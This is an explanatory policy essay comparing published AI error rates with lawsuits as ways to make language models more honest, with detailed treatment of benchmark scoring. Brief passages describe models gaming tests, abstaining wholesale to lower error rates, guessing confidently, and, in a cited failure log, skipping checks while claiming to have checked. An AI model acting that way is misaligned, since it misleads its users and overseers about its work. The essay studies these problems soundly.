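# Publishing AI Error Rates or Suing over AI Falsehoods: Which Makes Models More Honest?

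## What is being compared, and what would count as more honesty?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Their answers are fluent but can be false. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Developers have their own reasons to reduce hallucinations, and the law can add to those reasons in two broad ways.

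A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to give specified information to the public, to customers or to a regulator. Here the information would be how often a model gets facts wrong and where it tends to fail. Tort exposure is the risk that someone will sue over a civil wrong, such as defamation or negligence, and that a court will make the developer pay or change its conduct. Both put pressure on the company, but whether either makes its model more honest depends partly on what honesty means for a machine.

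### One false answer, before and after

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025), a paper on how regulators treat hallucination, recounts the case of a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT what it knew about him and got an invented story in which he had killed his own children. Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to someone else, that harms a person's or company's reputation. Here the man himself read the story, but it would also reach someone else if a prospective employer typed in his name and got the same answer.

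Under a disclosure mandate, the developer would have run a factuality evaluation, a test that scores a model's answers against known facts or supplied sources, long before the employer opened the chatbot. The results would probably have appeared in a model card, a document describing a model's uses, test results and limits (long versions are called system cards). If the card reported that the model often invents details about private individuals, a careful employer might have checked the story or chosen another product. Knowing that the results would be published, the developer might have trained the model towards abstention, which means saying it does not know or declining to answer. These effects concern the model's average accuracy, and the test is very unlikely to include the man's name. Once the employer has read the story, a mandate offers the man no correction and no money.

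Tort exposure can also work in advance, if the developer foresees claims and spends money to avoid them, but its distinctive use comes after the falsehood has appeared. The man can sue for damages, the money that a liable party must pay to the victim, and ask for an injunction, a court order that would make the developer stop producing the story. He may not win. In the United States, a public figure has to prove actual malice, which means publishing a statement while knowing it is false or with reckless disregard for whether it is, and it is not obvious whose knowledge counts when software composes the sentence. The man also has to find out about the story before he can sue, and he may never do so if the employer simply doesn't call back.

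### Correct models, honest models and candid developers

People often use "honest AI" for three separate things: a model whose statements are correct, a model that says only what it takes to be true, and a developer that is open about its model's faults. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, an early proposal for standards in this area, separated the properties that belong to the model itself. For any statement S:

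- a truthful system states S only if S is true;
- an honest system states S only if it believes S;
- an undeluded system believes S only if S is true.

A system that is honest and has no false beliefs must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and all its beliefs are true. An honest system with false beliefs will pass on its errors without intending to deceive.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. One prompt pressures the model to lie, and another draws out what it believes. The benchmark scores honesty by comparing the model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with the facts. Among the models in the study, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but not reliably more honest, so a falling error rate is not enough to show that models are becoming more honest.

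Whether the Norwegian answer was dishonest depends on the definition. The model probably had no belief about the man. The answer was dishonest under the definition in *Truthful AI*, because the model asserted something it did not believe. The MASK scoring would not count it as a lie, because it records cases without a consistent belief separately. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reserves "lying" for cases where the model knows the true answer and has been given a reason to deceive, such as a prompt that casts it as a salesperson who must sell no matter what. It classifies a wrong answer to a plain question as a hallucination.

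A workable definition of model honesty is that a model asserts only what it represents as true and does not overstate its confidence. The definition has to cover the Norwegian case, and the second condition does so because the chatbot overstated its confidence when it presented a guess as a record, whatever it "believed". The related technical term is calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers and says it is 80% sure of each, about eighty of them will be right.

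Even so, a model's beliefs are hard to determine. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) accepts that researchers can sometimes tell from a model's internal workings what it assesses to be true, but treats honesty as operationally undefined when they can't. That makes honesty hard to legislate for. Evans and colleagues concluded that standards should aim at truthfulness first, since an assessor can check a statement against the world without knowing what the system believes. They also warned that if false statements are rewarded and the only rule is "say what you believe", training may produce a system that believes convenient falsehoods.

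A developer's candour is separate from its model's honesty. A company can openly publish a high error rate or keep quiet about a low one. A disclosure mandate acts directly on candour and only indirectly on the model, so its value depends heavily on construct validity, which is how well a test measures the quality it is named for. If a test is labelled a measure of honesty but scores only whether answers are correct, even a candid developer will publish a misleading number.

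### How disclosure should work

The simplest way publishing error rates can help is through users, who see that one model invents facts more often than another and either switch or keep the model and check its answers. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, worked out the economics for ordinary products. In their model, a firm can pay to learn how much harm its product is likely to do. The social value of that information is the gain from buyers who would have stayed away without the good news, plus the gain from people who avoid a purchase they would have regretted because the news is bad.

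When disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good news and withhold bad news. Buyers are suspicious of silence, but they cannot tell a firm that found problems from one that never tested, so silence hurts a firm less than disclosing bad results would. A mandate stops firms from withholding results, but it also leads some to test less, because they must publish whatever they find. Polinsky and Shavell show that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society, depending on which effect is larger.

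This objection applies much more strongly to a duty to publish whatever the developer happens to know than to a duty to run a standard test and publish the score. Polinsky and Shavell themselves note that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate the testing. But regulators have limited knowledge, and the tests they require tend to be narrow. In one of the paper's examples, US rules required bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for anyone heavier.

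That model also differs from the Norwegian's problem because the people at risk in it are the buyers. An employer who uses a chatbot has some interest in not believing false claims about applicants, but most of the harm falls on the applicant, who never chose the product and whom customers' choices protect only weakly. A good published score may even hurt applicants. Li and colleagues warn of an "accuracy paradox", in which higher accuracy leads users to trust the model blindly and stop checking. An error in a highly rated model would then do more damage than the same error in a model that everybody doubts.

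Rivalry between developers is a second route, and it doesn't require many users to read model cards. Li and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Google already advertise accuracy when they launch models. A mandate could make such figures comparable and stop each company from choosing its own favourite test. Regulators can also use the figures to decide where to investigate or tighten the rules. The EU's AI Act, for instance, distinguishes general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks (such as the model behind a chatbot), from high-risk AI systems, which have a listed sensitive use such as hiring or credit scoring and are subject to stricter duties. The employer's chatbot could fall into either category, depending on how the employer uses it.

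### How liability should work

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), an encyclopedia entry, sets out the two basic liability rules. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any accident it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. In the theory, an injurer under either rule weighs the cost of care against expected damages, which are the probability of an accident multiplied by the payment that would follow.

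In a hypothetical case, a developer's chatbot produces 100 harmful falsehoods about people each year, and each does $50,000 of damage. A filter that costs $2 million a year would cut the number to 20. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, the filter saves it $4 million in damages, so it will buy the filter. If only one victim in ten sues, the saving shrinks to $400,000, which is less than the filter costs. Shavell's remedy is to raise damages to offset the chance of escaping liability, so each successful claimant in this example would receive ten times the harm.

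Negligence has a weakness that matters for AI in particular, because a court can ask whether a developer installed a known filter but will struggle to say how much research it should have done on calibration. Shavell gives research and development as an example of conduct that is hard to fit into a negligence standard. Courts also make mistakes, and under some assumptions firms take excessive care to reduce the risk of a mistaken finding against them. For a chatbot, this could well mean refusing to discuss named people at all.

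Lawsuits put pressure on developers through more than damages. An injunction can force a change even where the harm is hard to value in money, and a developer that expects to win still has to pay its lawyers. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system consumes a dollar or more, on average, for every dollar that reaches a victim.

### When liability beats regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) provides the standard framework for choosing between lawsuits and rules. It has four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to administer.

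Developers understand their models far better than any agency does, which favours liability because it lets them choose the precautions. But liability also relies on victims to notice harm, and a person harmed by an employer's private conversation with a chatbot may not notice. The defendant's ability to pay damages is a serious concern with a small firm that has built a product on someone else's model, but a minor one when one person sues one of the largest AI companies.

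Tort liability's biggest problem seems to be that injurers can escape suit. Some victims never learn that an answer was false, and many others suffer too little harm to make a claim worthwhile. Shavell's 2008 entry gives an example in which a precaution costing a hundredth of the harm would certainly prevent it, but the injurer never takes the precaution because a lawsuit costs more than the harm and so no one sues. Wrong answers about tax deadlines or drug interactions will often be like this, with harms that are individually small or hard to trace but large in total. Liability has an advantage in administrative cost, since the legal system spends money only when harm occurs, while a regulator generally has to spend more often.

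Shavell concluded in 1984 that liability should mainly govern activities that risk a typical tort, and that significant hazards to health or the environment need direct constraint. AI falsehoods seem to include both kinds. A fabricated murder accusation against an identifiable man resembles a typical tort, while medical errors scattered thinly across millions of conversations are closer to pollution. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), found that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better, and that using both is generally advantageous because regulators lack information and injurers sometimes escape suit or cannot pay.

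That result does not carry over directly to disclosure, because the regulation in Shavell's comparison constrains what a firm may do, while a disclosure mandate sets no standard of care. A developer that reports a 40% error rate complies as fully as one that reports 4%. Disclosure is a third instrument, which narrows the gap in knowledge and leaves buyers, rivals, regulators or courts to act on what they learn. A legislature could also combine it with liability through a safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from liability if it meets stated conditions, such as publishing test results.

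*Truthful AI* went further than disclosure, proposing that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognised as such. The threshold would rise as the technology improved. A statement more likely true than false could still fail if its wording suggested much more confidence than it deserved. Adjudication bodies would rule on challenged statements, and certification bodies would assess whole systems. The proposal borrows the idea of negligence from tort law but doesn't require proof of harm, which would help in cases where victims never sue. It would, however, require an institution with the power to rule on what is true, and the paper warns that political interests could capture such an institution for censorship or propaganda.

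### Four tests

A comparison of published error rates and lawsuits should start with which errors each can address. An average can reflect thousands of small mistakes that nobody would sue over, but it hides the single ruinous error that a lawsuit can address. Both methods may do little about the subtler faults in Li and colleagues' catalogue of hallucinations, such as flattery, oversimplification and a false impression of consensus.

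The comparison also depends on whether each approach rewards honesty or mere refusal. An honest model declines questions when it does not know the answer and answers the rest. But Evans and colleagues note that a system that makes no statements trivially satisfies their definitions of truthfulness and honesty. A model that declines every question about living people will not defame any of them, and it may also have a very low error rate if the test ignores abstentions.

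The third test is how much of the measured improvement would carry over to ordinary use, because a developer can evade either kind of pressure. It can train a model for the published benchmark or choose flattering test conditions. If sued, it can block the plaintiff's name without changing the model's underlying behaviour.

The last thing to compare is each approach's drawbacks. These include spending on testing and legal fees, useful answers that a nervous developer suppresses, and tests that a developer avoids because it would have to publish the results.

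## How are factual error rates calculated?

An error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses counted. The people who build a factuality evaluation decide which questions to ask, what counts as a wrong answer, and how to treat questions the model doesn't answer. Two teams can therefore report very different error rates for the same model without either making a mistake.

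The simplest design is the short-answer test. OpenAI's SimpleQA, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), consists of 4,326 short questions, such as when the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born, each with a single correct answer. Short questions make grading quick and fairly reliable, but OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that the score does not show whether a model that gets short answers right will also get long ones right.

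### Choosing the questions and fixing the answers

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the original test's reference answers were incorrect and that 119 of its questions asked when a Colombian municipality was founded. The team, at Google, cut the set to 1,000 questions in steps and rescored Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after each one. The model scored 55.1 on the original set (on a combined measure explained below). Removing and correcting questions and accepting approximately correct numbers raised the score to 58.4. The team then removed questions that every leading model got right, to leave room for improvement, and the score fell to 55.6. Since the model stayed the same, its score partly reflects how hard the test's makers wanted the test to be.

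How hard a question is also depends on the model answering it. When several questions shared a source, Haas and colleagues preferred one that OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. GPT-4o and two newer Claude models then scored about 4 points lower on the new set than on the old one. This filter may partly explain the drop, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's score did not fall, even though the filter also used its predecessor.

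Reference answers need a source that everybody will accept. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) sets out Google's rules for the no-search questions in its FACTS suite. Wikipedia must explicitly support every answer, and the answer must not change over time. Each answer must also be a name, a number or a short term, because a model could guess a yes or no. *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an article from Hacks/Hackers, a network of journalists and technologists, objects that Wikipedia has its own limitations as a standard of truth. The rules also exclude questions about nearly all private individuals, such as the Norwegian whom ChatGPT accused of murder.

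Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, automated most of this work in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). They built a software agent that wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative publications on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The agent also repaired or dropped bad questions. One draft asked which case had addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases could be correct answers, so the agent narrowed the question to a 2020 Privy Council decision.

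### Search, instructions and the grader

Next, the testers decide whether the model may look things up. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect results on SimpleQA Verified when models can use search. Without search, the best of the 13 models they tested answered 55.3% of the questions correctly. A developer could truthfully advertise either the score without search, which measures what the model has stored, or the score with search, which measures what a product can find.

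The wording of the prompt also affects the error rate. Jackson and colleagues tell each model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. The same model would probably guess more often without that instruction.

Another model usually grades the responses. SimpleQA's graders mark each one as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and AA-Omniscience adds a fourth grade for partly correct responses. One AA-Omniscience question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the response counts as an abstention.

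Real responses are often hard to grade. To find the hardest cases, Haas and colleagues had the grading model mark each response ten times, then read the responses whose marks varied most. Some were close to the reference answer. One model put the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 at 8,333 when the reference answer was 8,282, and the original grader marked this wrong. The new rules accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Changes like this alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4. Other responses listed several possible answers, which the new rules count as an abstention unless the response settles on one. Otherwise a model could get credit by listing every plausible answer.

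### Documents and long answers

People often ask a model to work from a document rather than answer quiz questions, for example to summarize a contract. Tests such as FACTS Grounding supply the document with the request and count a statement as an error if the document doesn't support it, even if the statement is true. The testers don't need an outside answer key, but they do need to check that the response is useful, because one cautious sentence can be faithful to a long document without answering the request.

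Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, gives results for a similar test by the company Vectara, in which models summarise news articles. The top 15 models had hallucination rates between 1.8% and 5.4%. These are far lower than the rates on closed-book quizzes, as one would expect when the model is given the text containing the facts.

For a long answer written without a source document, such as a biography, graders can split the text into single claims and check each one. LongFact, a 2024 set of prompts that call for long factual answers, is used with this kind of grading. Other models often do the splitting and checking, and each stage can add mistakes. In one dataset used in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), a Mistral model wrote the long answers and Google's Gemma extracted the claims. In another, an automated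 checker called FActScore labelled the claims as true or false.

Splitting answers into claims also changes what the error rate measures. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are false and each answer contains 20 claims. If errors are independent, the chance that an answer has none is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. The developer can then correctly report either a 5% error rate per claim or a 64% error rate per answer. Counting by claim also favours short answers. A biography with five safe, true facts scores better than one with 40 facts of which 38 are true, unless the formula also gives credit for how much the answer tells the reader.

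### Three models, one hundred questions

Grading produces counts, which the testers then turn into a rate. Suppose three models take the same test of 100 short questions. Model A answers everything and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Model C gets 5 right and abstains on the other 95.

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best |
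|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 60% | 50% | 5% | A |
| Errors per question | wrong ÷ all questions | 40% | 10% | 0% | C |
| Errors per attempted answer | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 40% | 16.7% | 0% | C |
| Wrong answers as a share of all that were not correct | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 100% | 20% | 0% | C |
| Right minus wrong | right − wrong | 20 | 40 | 5 | B |

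Each model ranks first on at least one measure. Model C has the best score on all three error rates, even though it is nearly useless. Accuracy has the opposite fault, because it penalizes an abstention as much as a falsehood. Li and colleagues reproduce a third-party ranking that equates a low hallucination rate with a high accuracy rate. The two are equivalent only for a model that always answers. Model B, for example, answers 50% of the questions correctly and 10% incorrectly, and abstains on the rest.

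AA-Omniscience uses the last two rows of the table, with partly correct answers added to the denominator of its "hallucination rate". Jackson and colleagues concede that a model that abstained on every question would score 0 on right minus wrong, which would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models they tested. They considered the case rare, since even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. But in a later ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. It presumably got few questions right, and a rate of 1% means that it almost never gave a wrong answer to the rest, so it looks a lot like Model C.

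SimpleQA's headline number, the F1 score, is the harmonic mean (an average that stays close to the lower of two numbers) of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right. Model A scores 60, Model B 62.5 and Model C 9.5, which seems a sensible order. The formula still rewards a lot of guessing. F1 equals twice the number of right answers divided by the sum of questions and attempts, so one more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 55.6, so any guess with a better than 28% chance of being right would raise its expected score.

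In 2025 results from Haas and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (39.9 versus 28.3) but also gave more wrong answers, about 60 per 100 questions versus about 16.

### Current scores, and a range that people misread

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced its test with version 1.1. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had made public, added new ones and switched to another grading model. The new set has 3,000 questions, and its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

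On Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a different model comes first under each of three formulas. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on right minus wrong answers with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46). Fable 5.1 leads on accuracy, with 68%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. In the original 2025 test, the best score on right minus wrong was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. The improvement since then is real, because most models score lower on the new questions than on the old ones.

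According to the published figures, Fable 5.1 gets 68 of every 100 questions right and has a net score of 46, so it must get 22 wrong. Its hallucination rate is those 22 wrong answers divided by the 32 questions it didn't get right, or about 69%. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than any other model in the ranking, but someone who saw only its hallucination rate could easily conclude that it gets most things wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and net score of 54 imply about 59 right and 5 wrong.

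People have already misunderstood a widely repeated statistic this way. The *AI Index Report 2026* states that hallucination rates across 26 top models ranged from 22% to 94%. The range comes from the original AA-Omniscience test, where Grok 4.20 Beta had the lowest rate and OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20B the highest. The 94% means that when gpt-oss-20B failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one 94% of the time instead of abstaining or getting it partly right. How often it was wrong overall also depends on how many questions it answered correctly. If it got half right, it would be wrong on 47% of all questions, and if it got a tenth right, it would be wrong on about 85%.

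A low rate can also mislead. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the second-lowest rate in Stanford's list, 26%. Jackson and colleagues reported the same rate for it and an accuracy of 16%, which works out to about 22 wrong answers for every 16 right ones. Stanford HAI comments that a lower rate implies that a model knows more or can better tell when it is unsure. However, a model can also lower its rate by declining more questions indiscriminately.

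Stanford's chapter summary added to the confusion by combining the 22% to 94% range with results from KaBLE, a separate test of whether models can distinguish knowledge from belief. The United Nations University (UNU) then attributed the range to KaBLE. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) made the same mistake and used the combined figures to argue that governance systems must assume any output might be confidently wrong. People writing about AI policy misread the number even though it was public, its formula was easy to find, and nobody was gaming it.

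### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave that response partial credit at most. The researchers, three at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, argue that this grading helps hallucinations persist.

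The paper begins with pretraining, when a model learns to produce text like the text it has read. Birthdays don't follow patterns as spelling does, so a model that hasn't learned a particular birthday can't tell the true date from the 364 false ones and will sometimes produce a false one. The paper proves that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. For facts without patterns, a simple estimate uses the share that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When the researchers asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

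Later training could teach the model to abstain in such cases. But developers want good benchmark scores, and under right-or-wrong grading, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than an abstention, which scores zero. Suppose Model B guessed on the 40 questions it now declines and got one in four right. It would gain 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, for a total of 60 right and 40 wrong, the same as Model A's. Its accuracy would rise by ten percentage points, but it would give four times as many false answers.

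OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable. Accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but a model can always abstain. Kalai and colleagues doubt that more specialised hallucination tests would get models to abstain as long as the mainstream benchmarks reward guessing, so they want to change how those benchmarks are scored.

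The argument shows that the incentive to guess is widespread, but it doesn't measure how much of the hallucination in today's models comes from that incentive. Developers can also train models not to guess, whatever the leaderboards reward.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold, t, and state it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being right. The expected score from answering is

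p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering is better than abstaining if this is more than zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) turns the condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p − pt > t − pt. The pt terms cancel, which leaves p > t. So the model scores best by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstaining otherwise.

With t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print it as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two-thirds.) Model A scores 60 − 3 × 40 = −60, Model B scores 50 − 3 × 10 = 20, and Model C scores 5. Other thresholds give other results:

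| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 40 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −40 | 5 |

When the threshold t is 0, the score is ordinary accuracy, and when t is 0.5, it is right answers minus wrong answers. Model A scores highest only when t is below 0.25, the success rate of the extra guesses it makes compared with Model B. Model C, which almost always refuses to answer, scores highest when t is above about 0.82, so even this rule can favour refusal if the penalty for an error is high enough.

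That table holds each model's answers fixed, but the proposal relies on models answering differently when the threshold is stated. A model told that the threshold is 0.9 should withhold its less certain answers, and Model B could avoid its negative score by doing so. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration, and an auditor can check for it by running the same test at several thresholds. Stating the threshold also makes the comparison fairer, because a single model could in principle score best under every penalty. When the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often scores best under some penalties and a model that rarely abstains scores best under others.

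### Do models respond to the price?

Experiments suggest that models often don't abstain when wrong answers are penalized. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers, but the models kept answering. Their average scores fell well below zero, especially on difficult tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Instructing the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made no real difference.

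*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o abstained more often as its confidence fell, although nobody had given it a threshold for abstaining. The paper estimated confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. At about 77% confidence, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer. Together with the penalty experiment, this suggests that a model can have a usable signal of its own uncertainty and still fail to adjust its threshold when the stakes change, though the two papers used different set-ups.

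Training might fix that. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026) uses the same scoring rule as the reward during training, and aims to produce one model that follows whatever threshold the user names. It reports that an earlier attempt failed, which the researchers involved blamed on noise from sampling thresholds across the whole range. Another group argued that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every error penalty at once, which counts against one model being best under all thresholds.

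The rule still works as a measure even if models respond poorly to it. A hospital choosing a chatbot would want to know if a model keeps guessing when errors carry a heavy penalty.

The idea has gained some support since 2025. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the argument, appeared in *Nature* in May. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its main ranking of models, where accuracy counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination for 5%. The proposal called for this kind of change to mainstream leaderboards, but a model that refused every question would receive the full 5%. Another component of the ranking, the 1,000-question HLE-Diamond, still scores answers only as right or wrong. The company penalizes hallucination much more heavily in a separate test of legal work, where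 a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, however good the rest of it is.

### What a mandate would have to fix

A legislator could avoid much of the dispute over formulas by requiring developers to publish the four counts: right, partly right, wrong and abstained. Anyone could then calculate every measure in this section and apply whatever penalty suited their own use. A single percentage doesn't allow this, and the label "hallucination rate" doesn't show what was measured, since Vectara uses it for document summaries and Artificial Analysis uses it for failed quiz questions.

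The counts still have to come from the same test, with the same version of the questions, the same languages and the same unit, whether that is a question, a claim or a whole answer. The prompt also needs to be identical, including any mention of abstaining or penalties. The mandate would have to specify whether the model can search and how much computing effort it may spend on each answer. Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.1 separately at different effort settings, and the public may not be using any of them.

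Grading needs a named model, fixed rules for hedged and partial answers, and a sample people check by hand. The rules should also require a margin of error. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 50% is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 50.9% on SimpleQA Verified and its older o3 scored 51.6%, which is weak evidence that o3 is more accurate.

If the law also requires a single headline score, someone has to decide how heavily to penalize a wrong answer, and that isn't a technical decision. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which varies with the application and its users. At t = 0.75, one false answer cancels three true ones. That penalty may be too lenient for questions about drug doses and too strict for help with a crossword, and the same general-purpose model may handle both.

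## Do factuality tests measure honesty?

The published scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on AA-Omniscience, a closed-book quiz from Artificial Analysis, imply about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Whether that figure measures honesty is a question of construct validity, an idea psychologists developed for qualities, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. For a published error rate, the answer depends on whether the test questions represent what people ask, whether the score predicts errors in real use, whether it separates a model that doesn't know from one that misrepresents what it knows, and whether different tests give similar results.

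Benchmark makers often leave such questions open. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. These were drawn from 46,114 papers presented at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing up to 2024. A keyword search cut the total to 2,189, a language model screened out all but 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a benchmark. For each one, the reviewers answered 21 questions about how its makers had defined what they were testing, chosen tasks, scored responses and supported their claims.

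About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used error margins or statistical tests when comparing results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, since agreement between two reviewers who read the same 46 papers averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers benchmarks of every kind and ends before AA-Omniscience appeared, so it gives readers a reason to ask for evidence that a factuality test is valid, but it doesn't establish whether any particular test is.

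### Questions that people don't ask

According to Bean and colleagues, 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on data that was easy to get. They give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it won't predict how well the model performs on larger numbers.

Factuality quizzes have their own biases. Their makers need questions with one undisputed answer, and several prefer questions that models get wrong. AA-Omniscience is better than most in that its questions come from professional fields such as law and health. But a lawyer who uses Fable 5.1 will more often want a draft or a summary than an isolated fact, and will usually let the model search, so the 22 errors per 100 could be far above the rate the lawyer sees. It could also be too low for someone who asks for long answers about obscure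 people, because long answers contain many claims and the quiz has hardly any questions about private individuals.

The answer keys for hard questions may also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense. A flawless physicist could therefore score as low as 84% on the 99 questions. Wrong answer keys matter more as models improve, because they account for a growing share of the remaining errors.

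### From the test to real use

Users almost never word a question the way the test does. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and gave both versions to six models. Accuracy fell by an average of 7 percentage points, and by nearly 20 in law and ethics. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a larger drop in GPT-4o's accuracy, from 98.2% to 64.4%, when the test conditions changed.

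Users also ask questions more than once, and a model that answers correctly one time may not do so the next. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 easy prompts in families of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

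Some of that fall is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time. The single-try score isn't wrong, but before automating a task, a hospital or a bank would want to know how consistently the model gets it right. The gap was far larger for weaker models. Across all 18 models, the difference between solving a family at least once and solving it every time ranged from about 8 to 80 points.

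The exam is not mainly a test of factual recall, so its results can't be used to estimate hallucination rates. One prompt shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once, so the exam probably overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. A factuality test could still use the same method, asking each question several times, in several wordings, and reporting how often the model was right every time.

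Models in real use also produce kinds of falsehood that quizzes don't test for. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, describes the company's findings from 886 sessions of real internal use. The model dominated benchmarks, but in daily work it skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. A list of recurring failures doesn't give an error rate, so it can't show that the benchmark scores were misleading about what they covered. But for someone who relies on a model to test software, a false "I checked it" is a bigger risk than a wrong date of birth.

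Researchers could settle the matter directly by drawing a random sample of real conversations, having people check the claims in them, and seeing whether the models that do best on the test also make the fewest errors in those conversations. Bean and colleagues found that 31% of the papers they reviewed made some comparison with a more realistic setting.

### Not knowing and misrepresenting

Suppose a model has no idea of the answers to 40 questions, states a guess for each as if it were certain, and gets 10 right. If honesty includes not overstating one's confidence, the model was dishonest 40 times. A factuality test would record 30 errors and 10 correct answers, and it would also mark an honest mistake wrong.

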